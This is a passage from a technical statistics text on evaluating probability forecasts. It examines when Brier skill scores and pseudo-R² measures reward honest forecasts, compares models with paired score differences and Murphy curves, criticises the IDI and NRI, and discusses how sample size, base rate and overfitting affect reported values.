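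Three events are enough to show this. They are independent, and a forecaster believes that each has a 20% chance of happening. The reference is the base rate of the three cases. If none or all of the events occur, the base rate is 0 or 1, the reference has a perfect score of 0, and the skill score is undefined because its denominator is zero. That leaves two possibilities:

| Events that occur | Probability | Probability if the skill score is defined | Sample base rate ȳ | Reference's Brier score |
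|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.384 | 0.8 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 2 | 0.096 | 0.2 | 2/3 | 2/9 |

The denominator is the same in both rows, so the forecaster maximizes the expected skill score by minimizing the expected Brier score. The best forecast is the average base rate, 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.4, which is twice the forecaster's real belief. The expected skill score is −0.08 for a forecast of 0.4 and −0.26 for an honest 0.2. H₀ is also the same in both rows, so the expected value of McFadden's R² is highest at 0.4 as well.

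The upward pull comes entirely from the undefined cases. The forecaster expects no events at all about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512), and the skill score ignores precisely those occasions. With more cases this almost never happens, and a weaker pull in the other direction takes over. For n events with the same believed probability, the best forecast is

p = E[1/(1 − ȳ)] / (E[1/ȳ] + E[1/(1 − ȳ)])

where the expected values cover only samples with a defined skill score. For 100 events with a 20% chance each, this gives 0.194. The forecast is now slightly too low, because ȳ(1 − ȳ) is smaller when fewer events occur, and those samples count for more.

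Murphy distinguished a skill score for individual forecasts from one for a whole collection. The individual score can encourage considerable hedging, whereas the collective score generally encourages only a little, and less as the collection grows. With 100 or more forecasts, the collective score is approximately strictly proper. The shift from 0.2 to 0.194 is consistent with this.

A skill score can be improper even when the reference forecast is chosen in advance. If the reference is always 0.3, its squared error is 0.49 when the event happens and 0.09 when it doesn't. For a single case, the skill score divides the model's squared error by the reference's, so the same error counts more than five times as much when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% then gets the best expected score by forecasting 4%. A reference of 0.5 avoids this because its Brier score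 is 0.25 and its log score is ln 2 whatever the outcome. With that reference, the Brier skill score and McFadden's R² are exactly proper for any number of cases.

### The Cox–Snell R² in small samples

The Cox–Snell R² is improper even when the reference is a constant forecast of 50%. Its formula implies the earlier result that the best-scoring forecast's odds are the true odds raised to the power n/(n + 2).

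Against a constant forecast of 50%, L₀ is (1/2)ⁿ, so L₀^(2/n) is always 1/4 and the measure is

Cox–Snell R² = 1 − (1/4) · L₁^(−2/n)

A forecaster who wants the highest expected value has to minimize the expected value of L₁^(−2/n). The likelihood L₁ is a product with one factor per case. If the cases are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, and the forecaster can treat each case separately. A case with true probability q and forecast p contributes

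q · p^(−2/n) + (1 − q) · (1 − p)^(−2/n)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

(p/(1 − p))^(1 + 2/n) = q/(1 − q)

so the odds of the best forecast are the true odds to the power 1/(1 + 2/n), which is the same as n/(n + 2). For a true probability of 0.2 the odds are 0.25. With one case the exponent is 1/3, the best odds are 0.63 and the best forecast is 0.386. With 100 cases it is 0.204.

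The pull towards 0.5 resembles risk aversion. A confident forecast that turns out wrong makes L₁ very small, and raising L₁ to a negative power makes the loss very large, while the gain from being right is limited.

The table compares the distortions for a forecaster who believes that each event has a 20% chance. Each entry is the forecast with the highest expected value:

| Number of cases | Brier skill score, sample base rate as reference | Brier skill score, 0.3 as reference | Cox–Snell R², 0.5 as reference |
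|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | undefined | 0.044 | 0.386 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.303 |
| 10 | 0.186 | 0.162 | 0.240 |
| 100 | 0.194 | 0.196 | 0.204 |

A forecasting contest with ten questions could notice these effects. A validation study with a thousand patients could not.

### Are skill scores proper?

The literature disagrees on whether skill scores and pseudo-R² measures are proper. Van Calster and colleagues classify the Brier skill score and McFadden's, Cox–Snell and Nagelkerke's R² as strictly proper. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, state that skill scores are generally improper even when they use a proper score. Jolliffe and Stephenson say that the Brier skill score with the sample base rate as the reference is proper only as the sample becomes very large, and that Simon Mason was wrong to call it proper in a 2004 paper.

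Both sides are right, but they are answering different questions. Someone comparing finished forecasts on the same cases, against the same reference, gets the same ranking from the skill score as from the proper score, because the denominator is the same for every forecast. The forecasting theorists ask what a person should report, before the outcomes are known, to maximize the expected skill score. The denominator is still uncertain at that point, so reporting one's true probabilities does not quite maximize that expectation.

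In large samples the two answers are nearly the same, which explains why Van Calster and colleagues' simulation showed no impropriety in these measures. For 1,000 people who all had a risk equal to the simulation's base rate, the forecast with the highest expected Brier skill score would be too low by only about 0.0004. One of the milder distortions in the simulation moved most forecasts by 0.04, a hundred times as much. Properness concerns expected values, so calling any of the four measures "strictly proper" requires the qualification "in large samples", at least when the sample base rate is the reference.

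However, the sample behind each denominator has to be large, not just the total sample. Suppose a health authority calculates a Brier skill score for each of 500 hospitals, with ten patients per hospital, and averages the scores. Even with 5,000 patients in total, a forecaster who believes that every patient's risk is 0.2 still does best by reporting 0.186, as the table shows for ten cases. Adding more hospitals of the same size would not help. Averaging skill scores over groups, one of the remedies for pooling, therefore brings back the incentive to hedge if the groups are small. Summing the penalties over all groups before dividing avoids most of this incentive.

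### Keeping the comparison honest

The safest remedy is to report the difference between the two mean scores, S_ref − S, instead of their ratio. The forecaster can't influence the reference's score, so honest forecasts maximize the expected difference whenever they minimize the expected score. This holds for any sample size and any reference that doesn't depend on the forecasts being judged. The choice of reference still matters. The model with a Brier score of 0.24 is 0.01 better than always forecasting the base rate of the evaluated cases and 0.05 better than always forecasting the old rate of 0.3.

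Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, gives another reason to prefer differences. The skill score of one forecaster against an equally good one is biased in small samples. For predictions of a quantity with independent, normally distributed errors, its expected value is 1 − n/(n − 2), which is −0.25 for ten cases and −0.02 for 100. In simulations with the Brier and log scores, the skill score was also biased, but the difference in scores showed no apparent bias. A significance test based on the skill score would therefore find the reference superior too often.

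A difference in log scores, unlike the ratio, also converts directly into the factor by which the model multiplied the typical probability of the observed outcome. In the example of married women in the labour force, the mean log score fell by 0.142, so the factor was e^0.142, or about 1.15. Readers can't calculate it from McFadden's R² of 0.208 unless they also know the base rate.

Reporting a score difference together with the reference's own score shows both the absolute and the relative improvement. An improvement of 0.01 in the Brier score removes 4% of the reference's error at a base rate of 0.5, but 51% at a base rate of 0.02, and a reader shown only the difference could easily miss this. Wheatcroft therefore goes too far in concluding that raw scores are better and that there is no persuasive case for the skill score form.

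If a single ratio is needed, the evaluator can fix its denominator before seeing the outcomes. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that the Brier skill score is proper if the denominator is π(1 − π), where π is a long-run base rate taken from other data, because this denominator is constant. However, a skill score of zero then no longer means that the model matched the reference on the evaluated cases. With π = 0.3, the denominator is 0.21, and the model with a Brier score of 0.24 has a skill score of −0.14, although a forecast of 0.3 for everyone would have done worse on the same cases.

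## Comparing two models on the same cases

When two models forecast the same cases, the reference forecast drops out of the comparison. Each model improves on the reference by S_ref − S, so the difference between the two improvements is the difference between the models' own mean scores. The comparison takes four steps:

1. Choose a strictly proper score before seeing any results.
2. Score both models on every out-of-sample case.
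3. In each case, subtract model B's score from model A's. A negative difference favors A.
4. Average the differences and calculate an interval for the average.

If the n cases are independent and the differences have a standard deviation of s, an approximate 95% interval is the average difference ± 1.96 s/√n. The bootstrap doesn't assume a normal distribution. It draws n cases at random from the original n, with replacement, and averages their differences. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. If the cases come in clusters, such as patients from the same hospital, the analyst should draw whole clusters.

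Forecasts made in sequence need more care because a model that does badly today may also do badly tomorrow. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test for this situation in 1995. It divides the average difference by a standard error that allows for correlation between nearby differences. For example, if differences on neighboring days have a correlation of 0.5 and those further apart have none, the variance of the average doubles and the interval becomes 41% wider.

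An interval for the difference between two models' scores is more informative than separate intervals for their pseudo-R²s. Suppose that two models have Brier scores of 0.160 and 0.155 on 1,000 new cases with a base rate of 0.3. Their Brier skill scores are 0.24 and 0.26. If the scores of individual cases have a standard deviation of 0.2, each skill score has a margin of error of about 0.06, so the two intervals mostly overlap. These intervals don't depend on the correlation between the two models' scores, but the interval for the difference does. With a correlation of 0.95, the interval for the difference of 0.005 in Brier score runs from 0.001 to 0.009. With a correlation of 0.5, it runs from −0.007 to 0.017. High correlations are common because a case with a surprising outcome usually has a bad score under both models.

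A likelihood-ratio test is the appropriate way to compare a model with an extended version of itself in-sample. Its statistic is 2n times the fall in the mean log score. When UCLA added a mathematics score to its model of 200 students, the statistic was about 13, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one extra predictor. Nancy Cook, in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, recommends starting with such a test. If the new predictor is useless, the two models' forecasts become nearly identical as the sample grows, and the usual normal approximation fails for measures such as the change in the concordance index.

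### When two strictly proper scores disagree

Step 1 matters because the choice of score can decide the winner. In an example with 20 cases, the event occurs in ten. For 19 of the cases, forecaster A gives a probability of 0.9 if the event occurs and 0.1 if it doesn't. In the remaining case the event occurs, but A gives it a probability of only 0.001. Forecaster B gives 0.75 in every case where the event occurs and 0.25 in every case where it doesn't.

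| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Brier score | 0.059 | 0.063 |
| Brier skill score | 0.762 | 0.750 |
| Mean log score | 0.445 | 0.288 |
| McFadden's R² | 0.357 | 0.585 |

A does slightly better than the other model on the Brier score but clearly worse on the log score. The penalty for A's one mistake is 0.998 under the Brier score, which cannot exceed 1, and 6.9 under the log score, which has no upper limit. If A had assigned that event a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, its Brier skill score would still be 0.762, but its McFadden's R² would fall to −0.141.

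The paired differences also show how little evidence 20 cases provide. A's Brier score is lower by 0.003, with a margin of about 0.10 either way, and its log score is higher by 0.16, with a margin of 0.67. These margins are rough because a single case accounts for nearly all the variation. In bootstrap samples, A has the better Brier score about 74% of the time and B has the better log score about 64% of the time. The bad forecast is missing from 36% of the samples, and A does better on both scores in all of them.

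Disagreements this large also occur among real forecasters. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had forecast the same 21 world events. The rank correlation between their Brier and log scores was only 0.15. One forecaster, who tended to give extreme probabilities, came third on the Brier score and last on the log score. Ten people are too few to estimate the correlation well, but the example shows that the choice of proper score can matter, contrary to a common assumption.

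### Proper scores as mixtures of decision costs

Forecasts usually serve decisions, and which errors matter most depends on the decision. Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose forecast risk is above a threshold θ. Treating someone who would have stayed well incurs a loss of 2θ, and failing to treat someone who falls ill incurs a loss of 2(1 − θ), where the factor of 2 is a convention. For a patient with true risk q, the expected loss is 2θ(1 − q) with treatment and 2(1 − θ)q without it. The two are equal at q = θ, so θ is the right threshold for these losses.

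A low threshold therefore means that missing a case is much worse than a false alarm. Cook mentions a threshold of 7.5% as a starting point for prescribing statins, which implies that a missed case is about 12 times as bad as an unnecessary prescription.

The loss at one threshold is a proper score, known as an elementary score. It isn't strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of θ the forecast falls. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) explain in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* that every proper score is a mixture of these losses over all thresholds, weighted by how much each threshold matters.

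Equal weights give the Brier score. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of p causes a false alarm at every threshold below p, and the total cost is

∫₀ᵖ 2θ dθ = p²

If the event happens, the forecast misses it at every threshold above p, and the total is

∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − θ) dθ = (1 − p)²

The log score weights each threshold θ by 1/(2θ(1 − θ)), so a threshold of 0.01 gets about 25 times as much weight as a threshold of 0.5. In the 20-case example, the event that A almost ruled out adds 0.009 to A's Brier score through thresholds between 0.001 and 0.1, but it adds 0.230 to A's log score through the same thresholds, which is more than B's entire lead.

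Choosing a score therefore means deciding which thresholds matter. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) recommends weighting them by the decisions users face. The log score suits users who will treat an event with a forecast probability of 0.001 as practically impossible, for instance by skipping a safety check. Merkle and Steyvers add that it suits a gambler who values wealth on a logarithmic scale. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, which is reasonable for a varied audience whose thresholds are unknown. But if all the doctors who use a model have thresholds between 5% and 15%, nine-tenths of that weight falls on decisions they will never make. This is a good reason to heed the warning in the title of *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*.

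Such doctors could use a score from the beta family, which has weights proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1). Setting α and β to 1 gives the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. Larger values concentrate the weight near α/(α + β). With α = 30 and β = 90, most of the weight is near 0.25. This score is still strictly proper, but it gives forecasters little incentive to be accurate far from 0.25. Merkle and Steyvers point out that someone who always forecasts 0.85 would get practically the same score under it as someone who always forecasts 0.5.

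### Murphy curves

A Murphy curve avoids the choice of weights by plotting a forecaster's average cost at every threshold. With the costs above, its height at 0.5 is the share of wrong yes-or-no predictions, and the area under it is the Brier score. Here are five points on the curves for the 20 cases:

| Threshold θ | Average cost for A | Average cost for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.050 |
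| 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.200 |
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.200 |
| 0.95 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

At a threshold of 0.2, B's forecasts of 0.25 cause ten false alarms, while A misses only one event. At 0.5, B makes no mistakes and A still misses that event. The curves cross several times, so some proper scores favor A and others favor B.

If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster scores at least as well under every proper score, because every proper score is a weighted average of the curve's heights. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015), which introduced the diagrams, also suggests plotting the difference between the two curves. This suits a paired comparison because each point on the plot is an average of paired differences and can have its own interval.

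Dimitriadis and colleagues drew Murphy curves for the solar-flare forecasts mentioned earlier. The curve for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration lies below the Korean agency's, so the American forecasts did better on these data for any intended use. The Korean and Dublin curves cross. Dublin's forecasts have lower loss at thresholds up to about 0.30, and the Korean forecasts do above 0.50.

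Splitting the Brier score into its parts helps explain why a forecaster does badly, which a Murphy curve doesn't show. Dublin's forecasts have better discrimination than the Korean ones (0.052 against 0.035) but much worse miscalibration (0.034 against 0.007). Isotonic recalibration would lower Dublin's Brier score from 0.193 to 0.159 and the Korean score to about 0.177. Recalibrated scores are somewhat optimistic, but these suggest that Dublin had the more informative model.

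*Murphy Diagrams* (2017), which extends the method to forecasts of financial risk, acknowledges that crossing curves can leave a comparison undecided. An analyst who must name a winner then has to choose weights, but one advising a particular user can compare the curves near that user's threshold.

### The integrated discrimination improvement

Medical researchers often compare a risk model with a version that adds a new marker, such as a blood test. For years they judged the marker by the change in the concordance index, which barely moves when the model already contains the main risk factors. Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues (2008) proposed two more sensitive measures in *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker*.

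The integrated discrimination improvement (IDI) is the new model's Tjur's R² minus the old model's. The net reclassification index (NRI) counts moves between risk categories:

NRI = (share of events moving up − share moving down) + (share of non-events moving down − share moving up)

A later "category-free" version counts any increase in a forecast as a move up and any decrease as a move down.

Their example used 3,264 participants in the Framingham Heart Study, 183 of whom developed coronary heart disease within ten years. Adding HDL cholesterol to the model raised the concordance index from 0.762 to 0.774, but the increase was not statistically significant. The IDI was 0.009 (p = 0.008). With risk categories divided at 6% and 20%, the new model moved 29 people with the disease to a higher category and 7 to a lower one. Among the other 3,081 participants, it moved 173 up and 174 down. The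 NRI was therefore 22/183 + 1/3,081 = 0.121 (p < 0.001).

Pencina and colleagues present this as an improvement that the concordance index could have missed. But they also report that the Akaike information criterion (minus twice the log-likelihood plus twice the number of coefficients) fell from 2,779 to 2,762. With one extra coefficient, that implies a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 19, so a standard test had already shown that HDL cholesterol adds information.

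The more serious objection is that exaggerated forecasts raise the IDI, just as they raise Tjur's R². Jørgen Hilden and Thomas Gerds made this case in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*. In their examples the NRI had the same weakness, but the Brier score and the concordance index did not.

The category-free NRI is even easier to inflate than the IDI. In the population with true risks of 0.7 and 0.3, changing the forecasts from the true risks to 0.9 and 0.1 moves 70% of the events up and 30% down, and does the reverse for the non-events. The NRI is therefore 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Moving the forecasts only to 0.701 and 0.299 gives the same 0.8, because the index depends on the direction of each move and not its size.

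Nobody has to exaggerate on purpose for this to happen. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, used a simulated cohort of 10,000 people with a baseline risk score, one useful marker and four useless ones. They fitted logistic regressions to 419 randomly chosen people and tested them on the other 9,581:

| Change from the baseline model | Useful marker added | Four useless markers added |
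|---|---|---|
| Concordance index | +0.034 | −0.012 |
| Category-free NRI | 0.690 | 0.129 |
| Two-category NRI, cut at 1% risk | 0.065 | 0.023 |

The useless markers made the forecasts worse, as the concordance index shows, but both versions of the NRI were positive and highly significant. In 100 repetitions of the exercise, the category-free NRI wrongly showed a significant improvement 62 times, the two-category NRI 82 times, and the concordance index never.

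Overfitting probably explains much of this. The useless markers received coefficients as large as −0.57 by chance, and the coefficient of the baseline score rose from 2.03 to 2.09, which spreads the forecasts out slightly. Testing on new people doesn't remove the problem, because the miscalibrated forecasts aren't corrected first. Pepe, Fang and colleagues prove with a theoretical example in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* (2013) that a miscalibrated model with an uninformative marker can have a positive NRI. They prefer measures such as the Brier score, which miscalibration can't inflate.

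### Does calibration rescue these indices?

*Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models*, a 2014 paper by Leening, Steyerberg, Pencina and colleagues, gives the defenders' reply in its title. Cook likewise accepts the IDI as a measure of effect if the models are well calibrated.

The reply is correct for the IDI, but it implies that the measure is largely redundant. When two models are exactly calibrated, the IDI equals the difference in their Brier skill, which an analyst could calculate directly without assuming calibration.

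The assumption is also hard to check closely enough. Suppose that an old model gives the honest forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 to 1,000 people, 500 in each group, and a new model gives 0.72 and 0.28. The observed frequency in each group has a standard error of 0.02, so a calibration check would usually miss the error. The expected results are:

| | Expected change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Tjur's R² (the IDI) | +0.016 | 0.0012 |
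| Brier score | +0.0004 | 0.0006 |

The IDI is almost 14 standard errors above zero, which looks like overwhelming evidence for a model that is slightly worse. Its standard error is computed from the same kind of paired differences as in the recommended procedure, but pairing can't make an improper measure proper. The change in the Brier score slightly favors the better model and is correctly inconclusive.

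Recalibrating the models first is a better defense. Pencina and colleagues suggested multiplying all forecasts by the observed event rate divided by the mean forecast. That changes nothing here, because both are 0.5. A full recalibration would turn 0.72 and 0.28 back into 0.7 and 0.3 and bring the IDI to zero. Cook reports that Leening and colleagues suggest recalibrating both models when the question is whether a marker adds discrimination in a new population. The IDI can be used for that purpose if the recalibration is good, but a hospital can't use it to choose between two finished models, because patients will receive the original forecasts with their errors.

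For the category-free NRI, even perfect calibration isn't enough. Imagine 1,000 people in four groups. The old model gives each group its true risk. The new one can no longer tell the two high-risk groups apart, or the two low-risk groups, and gives each pair its average risk:

| People | Events | Old forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 450 | 270 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
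| 450 | 180 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

Both models are exactly calibrated, but the new one has lost information. Its Brier skill score is 0.068, down from 0.100, and the IDI correctly shows the same fall of 0.032. Yet the category-free NRI is +0.20, because forecasts rise for 275 of the 500 events and fall for 225, with the counts reversed for the non-events. The NRI counts only the direction of each change, so the 900 people whose forecasts move by 0.03 and raise the index outweigh the 100 whose forecasts move by 0.27 and lower it.

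## Deciding whether a value is large

A paired comparison shows which of two models forecasts better, but both may be poor. To judge a single model, people usually look at the size of its pseudo-R², which depends not only on the quality of the forecasts but also on how much the true risks vary from case to case, how common the event is, and whether the evaluator scores the model on the same data used to fit it.

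### How much the true risks vary

If every forecast equals the true risk q, the expected Brier score is the mean of q(1 − q). In a large sample, with q̄ as the mean risk, this gives

Brier skill score = Var(q) / (q̄(1 − q̄))

This is the highest value a forecaster can expect without more information about the cases. It reaches 1 only if every risk is 0 or 1. For McFadden's R², the highest attainable value is 1 minus the ratio of the mean entropy of the individual risks to the entropy of the mean risk, q̄.

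| True risks | Highest Brier skill score | Highest McFadden R² |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 in equal shares | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| 1.5% and 0.5% in equal shares | 0.0025 | 0.024 |

If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their variance is 1/12 and q̄(1 − q̄) is 1/4, so perfect forecasts, which equal each patient's true risk, have a Brier skill score of 1/3. If other doctors handle the clearer cases and a clinic receives only the patients with risks between 0.3 and 0.7, the same forecasts have a skill score of only 0.053.

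In the last row, one group has three times the risk of the other, even though both scores are close to zero. A screening program that invited only the higher-risk half would reach 75% of the people who go on to have the event. McFadden's R² is almost ten times the Brier skill score here because the log score gives more weight to differences between small probabilities.

The attainable value also depends on what the forecaster can measure. Suppose a group of patients all appear to have a risk of 10%, so that no forecast can beat the base rate. A new blood test then splits them into halves with risks of 2% and 18%. The highest attainable Brier skill score rises from 0 to 0.07, although nothing about the patients has changed. A low value can therefore mean either that the model uses its predictors badly or that the predictors contain little information.

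Hoessly simulated this ceiling for more realistic populations. He fitted logistic regressions for osteoporosis and smoking to an American health survey from 2007–2008, treated the fitted risks as true, and drew new outcomes from them. He also used artificial populations with an average risk of 0.5. The table converts his median Brier scores for perfect forecasts into skill scores:

| Population | Base rate | Median Brier score | Approximate Brier skill score |
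|---|---|---|---|
| Risks spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.33 |
| Risks moderately concentrated around 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| Smoking | 0.263 | 0.168 | 0.13 |
| Osteoporosis | 0.07 | 0.054 | 0.17 |

Perfect forecasts of smoking have almost the same Brier score as perfect forecasts of evenly spread risks, but less than half the skill score. Dividing by the reference forecast's score does correct the earlier misleading comparison, in which osteoporosis forecasts that were 0.1 too high scored better than perfect smoking forecasts. Those osteoporosis forecasts have a skill score of only about 0.02.

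The correction fails when two populations have the same base rate but different spreads of risk. Hoessly added random errors of up to 0.2 in either direction to the forecasts for a population with evenly spread risks. These flawed forecasts had a median Brier score of 0.179, a skill score of 0.28. Perfect forecasts for a population with more concentrated risks have a skill score of only 0.20.

Chance also matters when the ceiling is low. In samples of 300 cases, perfect forecasts scored worse than the base rate 6% of the time for risks spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, 3% of the time for risks from 0.3 to 0.7, and 2% of the time for osteoporosis. Samples of this size are common; in a review of clinical prediction models cited by Hoessly, a quarter of the samples had about 350 cases or fewer.

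### High values for wrong models

Suppose two equally large groups have true risks of 0.99 and 0.01, and a model forecasts 0.9 and 0.1. Its expected Brier score is 0.09² + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.018, which gives a Brier skill score of 0.93, and its McFadden R² is 0.82. Yet in the low-risk group the model forecasts ten times as many events as occur.

A pseudo-R² is therefore not a test of fit. A goodness-of-fit test asks whether the observed frequencies differ from the forecasts by more than chance can explain. The best-known one, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, sorts the cases by forecast and usually divides them into ten groups. If a group of m cases has o events and a mean forecast of p̄, it adds

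(o − mp̄)² / (mp̄(1 − p̄))

to the test statistic. With 100 new cases in each of the two groups above, the model forecasts 10 events in the low-risk group and about 1 occurs. That group adds 81/9 = 9 to the statistic, and the other group adds the same. If the forecasts were right, a total of 18 would occur in only about one sample in 8,000. By contrast, honest forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 have an expected total of just 2, even though their Brier skill score is only 0.16.

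Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, count more than fifty goodness-of-fit and calibration procedures and compare over twenty of them in simulations. They find that researchers keep using the Hosmer–Lemeshow test largely because their software includes it. The test's result depends on how the predictions are grouped, it misses several kinds of error, and it behaves erratically in very large samples.

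Five less familiar tests performed better in their simulations. The McCullagh and Osius–Rojek tests standardize a sum of squared errors, the le Cessie–van Houwelingen test smooths the errors over the range of the predictors, and the Stute–Zhu test adds up the errors in order of the forecast. The GiViTI test fits a flexible curve to the relationship between forecasts and outcomes. Even good tests can miss a real fault. In a well-known low-birth-weight dataset, a model that left out interactions between predictors passed nearly every test, and only sensitive tests combined with a calibration curve revealed the omission.

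Even a constant forecast of the correct base rate can pass the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, so these tests can't replace a skill score.

### Values at different base rates

By the conversion formula given earlier, a McFadden R² of 0.20 at a base rate of 0.5 corresponds to a Nagelkerke R² of 0.32, while a McFadden R² of 0.22 at a base rate of 0.1 corresponds to 0.28. The two measures therefore rank these data sets in opposite order. We can't tell from either ranking which model makes better use of its predictors.

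To see how far the base rate alone can move the values, take two equally large groups and keep the odds of the event nine times as high in one as in the other. The forecasts equal the true risks throughout:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.1 | Base rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.177 and 0.023 | 0.018 and 0.002 |
| Brier skill score | 0.250 | 0.065 | 0.006 |
| McFadden's R² | 0.189 | 0.113 | 0.066 |
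| Cox–Snell R² | 0.230 | 0.071 | 0.007 |
| Nagelkerke's R² | 0.307 | 0.148 | 0.069 |

All four measures fall as the event becomes rarer. The Brier skill score falls by a factor of about 40, while McFadden's R², the most stable, falls by nearly two-thirds.

In Smith and McKenna's simulations, McFadden's R² hardly changed with the base rate. They made the outcome rarer by moving the cut-off into the tail of a normally distributed variable, which also increased the odds ratio between cases with different predictor values. This increase offset the fall in R² that the lower base rate would otherwise have caused. McFadden's R² is therefore insensitive to the base rate only for some ways of changing it.

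### Comparing a value with ordinary R²

The simulation also shows why a reader can't apply standards for linear regression to a pseudo-R². Smith and McKenna drew 12,500 samples and varied the correlation between the four predictors. Each predictor always had a correlation of 0.5 with the continuous outcome, so predictors that overlapped less explained more of it together. These are the averages:

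| Measure | Predictors correlated 0.1 | Predictors correlated 0.5 | Predictors correlated 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary R², continuous outcome | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Veall–Zimmermann R² | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Nagelkerke's R² | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Efron's R² | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| McFadden's R² | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Cox–Snell R² | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The Veall–Zimmermann R² is also based on likelihood. It equals D/(1 + D) divided by the largest value that ratio can take, where D is twice the fall in the mean log score from the null model to the fitted model. For UCLA's 200 students it is 0.49, close to the McKelvey–Zavoina R² of 0.52 for the same data.

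Under the psychologist Jacob Cohen's widely used guidelines for linear regression, an R² of 0.13 is medium and 0.26 is large. By those standards, the effect in the middle column is large on the first three measures and medium on the other three. Smith and McKenna warn against using such guidelines and suggest that pseudo-R²s may need less strict ones. They also doubt that matching the ordinary R² is a good goal.

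### McFadden's range of 0.2 to 0.4

Under the most popular guideline for pseudo-R²s, a McFadden R² between 0.2 and 0.4 is an excellent fit. Authors disagree about where McFadden wrote this. *A Modification of McFadden's R² for Binary and Ordinal Response Models* cites his 1974 chapter and also applies the range to its own modified measure. *Understanding Mode Choice Behavior of People with Disabilities* (2025), a study of travel in Utah, takes the rule from a textbook published in 2000 and concludes that values of about 0.31 indicate good prediction.

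The remark most likely comes from McFadden (1977), in *Quantitative Methods for Analyzing Travel Behaviour of Individuals*, a review of methods for modeling choices such as whether to drive or take the bus. It warned readers used to linear regression that McFadden's R² tends to be much lower than the ordinary R², so a value that looks disappointing may be respectable. It was not a threshold for accepting a model, and it was based on experience with one type of data.

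Transport researchers also don't always use the base rate as the reference. *Note on Goodness-of-Fit Statistics for Probit and Logit Models* shows that if the reference forecast gives every alternative the same probability, the minimum of the index depends on how many people in the sample chose each alternative, when one would expect it to be zero. Suppose that 90% of commuters drive and 10% take the bus. A model that gives every commuter these two probabilities has a mean log score of 0.325, against 0.693 for a forecast of 50% each, so its McFadden R² is 0.53. This is above the "excellent" range, even though the model has no predictors. Shares of 76% and 24% are enough to reach 0.2.

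Even with the base rate as the reference, the range is a poor guide. Perfect forecasts of risks between 0.3 and 0.7 can't score above 0.04, while incorrect forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.82 when the true risks are 0.99 and 0.01.

In *Log-likelihood-based Pseudo-R2 in Logistic Regression*, Hemmert, Schons and colleagues (2018) derive more careful benchmarks from 274 published logistic regression models, taking the sample into account. A researcher can use these benchmarks to judge whether a value is unusual in the literature, but not whether the forecasts are good. The published models differ in how predictable their outcomes were, and many of their values were probably calculated on the same data used to fit the models.

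### What fitting adds

Reusing the fitting data can produce a respectable value from nothing. Suppose that an analyst has 100 cases, half of them with the event, and fits a logistic regression with ten predictors that are pure noise. In large samples, twice the resulting gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution with a mean of 10, one for each useless predictor. The expected gain is therefore 5. The null model's log-likelihood is −69.3, so the expected McFadden R² is

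5 / 69.3 ≈ 0.07

On new cases, the model predicts worse than the base rate because its coefficients describe accidental patterns in the old cases. Its expected McFadden R² on new cases is about −0.07, roughly as far below zero as its R² on the old cases was above zero. With only 100 cases, both values are probably somewhat further from zero than these approximations.

Adding k useless predictors raises the in-sample McFadden R² by about k/(2nH₀), where H₀ is the entropy of the base rate. The increase is larger for rare events because H₀ is smaller. With 1,000 cases, ten useless predictors add 0.007 at a base rate of 0.5 but 0.025 at a base rate of 0.05.

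The adjusted McFadden R² subtracts a penalty for the number of predictors k:

Adjusted McFadden R² = 1 − (ln L₁ − k) / ln L₀

Half of the penalty removes the expected gain from fitting noise, and the other half accounts for the expected loss on new cases. For the ten noise predictors, the adjusted value is 0.072 − 10/69.3 = −0.072, which matches the expected value on new cases. The adjusted R² of linear regression has a smaller penalty, so its expected value is zero for useless predictors.

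Joel Horowitz's 1983 paper *Statistical Comparison of Non-Nested Probabilistic Discrete Choice Models* proposed an early correction of this kind for comparing two models when neither is a special case of the other. In the Utah travel study, which used a large model, the log-likelihoods of −1,061 for the model and −1,667 for the null model give a McFadden R² of 0.36. Subtracting a penalty of 83 for the estimated parameters from the model's log-likelihood reduces the R² to 0.31.

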